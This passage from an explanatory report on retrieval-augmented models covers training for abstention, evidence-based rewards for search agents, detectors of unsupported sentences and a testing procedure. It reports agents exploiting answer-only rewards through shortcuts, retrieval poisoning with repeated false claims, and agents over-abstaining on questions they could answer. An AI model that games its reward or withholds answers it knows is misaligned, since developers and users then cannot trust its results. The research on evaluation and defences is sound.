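The method is a remedy when a model ignores retrieved documents, but it does not prevent fallback when those documents lack the needed evidence. As Shi and colleagues note, a document that does not change the model's original probabilities does not change the adjusted ones either. If a search for the head of Dunmore Tools returns only a product catalogue, "Quist" may remain as likely as before.

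### Training a model when to use its memory

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, trained models to abstain only when both memory and the document fail. They first asked each question ten times without a document. They counted a fact as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if none were, and dropped the questions in between. They then paired each of 1,000 questions with four texts: the original passage, a version with a different answer, a random passage, and a related passage without the answer.

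The models learned to follow the first two kinds of text. With the other two, they learned to give the stored answer if they knew it and to abstain if they did not. The table compares this training with similar training without abstention, for Llama 3 8B. TriviaQA was one of the training sets, but the biomedical questions of BioASQ were new to the model.

| Question set and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
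|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, without abstention | 75.5% | 0% | 24.5% |
| TriviaQA, with abstention | 67.9% | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| BioASQ, without abstention | 63.1% | 0% | 36.9% |
| BioASQ, with abstention | 55.6% | 21.2% | 23.2% |

The training cut wrong answers by more than a third, but it also removed some correct ones. Especially on unfamiliar question sets, the model often abstained when the document was merely unhelpful, even though it knew the answer. Kim and colleagues found the same fault in Llama 3 70B without this training. When told to abstain if neither the document nor its memory helped, the model abstained on 43.3% of the questions it could answer from memory.

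The models were also trained as if documents were always right. Because they learned to accept passages with substituted answers, they would presumably accept many false documents too.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which has the opposite aim. It trains a model to keep correct stored answers when documents are misleading. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score well. The model answers each question both with and without documents. If an answer given without documents is correct, the training also makes it more likely when the documents are present. If that answer is wrong, the penalty is often smaller than usual, so that the model does not stop using its stored knowledge altogether.

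The next table compares Knowledgeable-R1 with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions supplied with several statements. The statements were either all true or included false ones. The model is Qwen2.5-7B, and "memory" refers to what it could answer before training.

| Source with the right answer | Correct after ordinary training | Correct with Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and documents | 93.2% | 95.2% |
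| Memory only | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Documents only | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Neither | 10.4% | 22.6% |

Knowledgeable-R1 gains most when memory was right and the documents were wrong. It loses three points when only the documents were right, as they would be for a changed fact. The paper reports no degradation when documents are accurate, but in its results Knowledgeable-R1 scores about two to four points below ordinary training on four of six such tests. Giving more weight to answers that use the documents can reduce this gap, but it makes the model somewhat less resistant to false documents.

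Half the documents used in this training were false. A model trained this way may learn to discount text that contradicts its firmly stored knowledge, and a true report that Paul Denham has replaced Quist would look much like the made-up claims in those documents. Experiments on facts that do not change cannot rule this out.

The same trade-off appears without any training. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models either to use only the documents or to use memory as well. The documents-only instruction raised accuracy by up to 23 points when the documents differed from memory and answers that followed the documents counted as correct. It lowered accuracy by up to 17 points when the documents contained the right answer and the model also knew it. In samples of the answers lost in the second case, between 52% and 98%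 were "I don't know", depending on the model and question set. The models had failed to find the relevant passage and were no longer allowed to answer from memory.

In a milder approach, Cao and colleagues had models draft an answer from memory, then added the draft to the prompt with the retrieved text. Retrieval then made fewer correct answers wrong, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones.

### Rewarding search agents for evidence or abstention

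Developers often train search agents by rewarding only a correct final answer. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that this reward cannot distinguish an answer found by searching from one that the agent recalled after a redundant search. Such rewards also give the agent no reason to abstain. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this kind of reward and then deleted the evidence for a set of test questions. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training but on only 3% to 14% afterwards.

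Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that a small reward for abstaining, the obvious correction, can backfire. When they trained an agent from scratch with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.05 for an abstention, it abstained 99.9% of the time. An untrained agent can easily abstain, but it seldom completes the several searches needed for a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward for abstaining depend on the question. They first measured how often an earlier version of the agent answered each training question correctly. If that share is *p*, the basic reward is 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the reward encourages the agent to try. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 points on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. A further adjustment lowers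 the reward if the agent abstains more than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less.

For an agent that had already learned basic searching, this method reduced wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions, while correct answers fell only from 55 to 53. It requires an extra run over all the training questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents may abstain more on subjects on which models have little stored knowledge, such as minority cultures, so people who ask about those subjects would get fewer answers.

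Unlike this reward, the *EchoSpec* reward depends on where a correct answer came from. Yang and colleagues trained agents on altered versions of a Wikipedia collection. In some versions, they added copies of a true or false claim. In others, they deleted the passage that answered the question or rewrote it to give a different answer. The table shows how each method scores the outcome of a search.

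| Outcome | Ordinary reward | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, evidence found | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, evidence available but not found | 1 | 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Right answer from memory, evidence deleted | 1 | 1 | −λ |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −λ |
| Abstention, evidence available | 0 | More for harder questions | 0 |
| Abstention, evidence deleted | 0 | More for harder questions | 1 |

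Once an agent has found the evidence, the penalty λ makes answering worthwhile only if the agent's chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, rearranged. As the third row shows, the method penalizes fallback even when the stored answer is true. That suits a tool that must never go beyond its documents, but it discourages a general assistant from using correct knowledge. Agents also earn a bonus for finding the evidence, whatever they then answer.

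*EchoSpec* training made agents less vulnerable to repeated falsehoods. Adding eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection overturned 58% to 73% of the correct answers that other agents had given without them, compared with 29% to 31% for agents with the training. The copies work mainly by filling the top search results, so an agent stops before it reaches the real evidence. Even the *EchoSpec*-trained agents found that evidence only 26% to 27% of the time. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading search agents.

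Other methods from 2026 reward parts of the search. *Search-G1* estimates whether the agent needed to search and whether its answer depended on what it found. It then rewards answering directly when memory is enough and relying on the evidence when it is not. *Chaining the Evidence* adds rewards for covering all parts of a question and for linking cited facts to one another. *EG-GRPO* uses the evidence labels in artificial training questions to reward individual steps. An agent trained in these ways should gain less from shortcuts, but its developer needs either to know which evidence each question requires or to have another model judge it.

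### Checking an answer after the model has written it

A user can also check a finished answer for unsupported statements. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) uses nearly the same comparison as context-aware decoding. A scoring model calculates how probable each sentence in the answer is with and without the documents. If removing the documents makes a sentence much less probable, the sentence probably depends on them. If the probability hardly changes, the method flags the sentence for review.

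The score is the average difference per token between the log-probability with the documents and without them. If each token in a sentence has a probability of 0.5 with the documents and 0.1 without them, the score is ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. If the probabilities are 0.40 with the documents and 0.35 without them, the score is only about 0.13, so that sentence is more suspicious.

Bouke measured how often the method ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts, the method scored 0.72 to 0.75 with six scoring models. A language model that judged each sentence directly scored 0.85. The smallest scoring model needed about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing power, so the method could serve as a first check before a more accurate one.

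Comparing a sentence's probability with and without the retrieved document works worst on short factual answers, where the score fell to 0.60. If the scoring model already knows a fact, removing the document hardly changes the sentence's probability, so a well-supported sentence looks unsupported. The scoring model is also usually not the one that wrote the answer. A small change in probability therefore suggests that the sentence could be written without the documents, but it does not show that the model that wrote it used its memory.

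Removing one passage at a time can also suggest which passage each sentence came from. Three people checked the suggested passages for 120 supported sentences and found that 58% fully supported the sentence and another 24.5% partly did. Wallat and colleagues pointed out that even full support would not prove where the answer came from. This check also would not flag an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated page.

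### A four-part test before relying on a system

A prospective user can learn more by testing the whole system, including its search tool and hidden instructions. The user first runs the system normally on questions typical of the intended use and counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Four variations of this test then help show where the correct answers come from.

First, the tester asks the same questions several times each without the search tool. Next, the tester restores the tool but removes the documents that support the answers. Deleting one page is rarely enough, because others may repeat the fact. Yang and colleagues searched their collection with the question, the answer and the deleted passage, and kept removing passages until none of the results gave the answer.

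For the third variation, the tester replaces the names in both the questions and the documents with invented ones. The fourth uses facts from after the model's training cutoff. These should include facts about new entities and changed facts about familiar ones, and the tester should record the old version of each changed fact.

| Variation | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Correct in most attempts | The model has probably stored the fact, so a correct answer in the ordinary run does not show that it used the documents |
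| Closed-book | Wrong or abstains | The model cannot recall the fact from this question, though it may still have stored it |
| Supporting documents removed | Still correct | The model used memory, guessed, or found a clue in the remaining text |
| Supporting documents removed | Abstains | The system respects the limits of its evidence, but loses a correct answer if it succeeded closed-book |
| Supporting documents removed | Wrong | The system guessed, recalled something false or copied from irrelevant text |
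| Names replaced | Score falls sharply | Familiar names helped the model or the retriever |
| Names replaced | Score hardly changes | The system does not need to recognize the names, though it may still fail on changed facts or unfamiliar rules |
| Facts after the cutoff | Correct | The system probably found and used new information |
| Facts after the cutoff | Gives the former answer | The model relied on memory or on an old page, and the retrieved text can show which is likelier |
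| Facts after the cutoff | Other wrong answer or abstention | The search failed, or the model did not use what it found |

If the score falls when the names change, the tester can repeat that run with all the needed documents in the prompt. If the gap then disappears, it probably came from the search, as it did in *SynthWorlds*. Cao and colleagues also suggest testing the system with the documents reordered and with more documents added. A reliable system should give the same answer in any order and do no worse with more documents.

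Small tests give rough results. If a system answers 35 of 100 new questions correctly, the margin of error is about nine percentage points in either direction. With 400 questions, it is about five.

### From a test score to expected reliability

Even an accurate score applies only to the mix of questions in the test. If a share *k* of the questions concerns known material, and the system correctly answers a share *a* of these and a share *b* of the rest, its overall score is *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *b*.

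Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on known material and 35% of the time on new material. On a test where 60% of the questions concern known material, it scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 35 = 68%. A firm then uses it mainly for recent events and small companies, so only 10% of the questions concern known material. The expected score falls to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 35 = 40.5%, although the system has not changed.

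The firm could not have predicted this from the 68% score alone, because other systems can reach the same score in other ways. The table adds a second system that stores less knowledge but searches better. All the figures are illustrative and do not come from any real product.

| System | Correct on known material | Correct on new material | Test that is 60% known | Use that is 10% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
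| A | 90% | 35% | 68% | 40.5% |
| B | 75% | 57.5% | 68% | about 59% |

A buyer who saw only the overall test scores would consider the systems equal. To choose between them, the buyer needs separate scores for questions about new and known material, and an estimate of how many questions will be of each kind. This comparison also assumes that new questions in use will be about as hard as those in the test and that similar documents will be available.

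The calculation should score changed facts separately. A system may easily find a new company's address but still name the former head of a familiar company, and a single score for "new material" would hide the difference. The calculation should also count wrong answers and abstentions separately. System A, at 40.5% correct, might abstain on all the remaining questions or answer them all wrongly, and a user who cannot check the answers would be far safer if it abstained.
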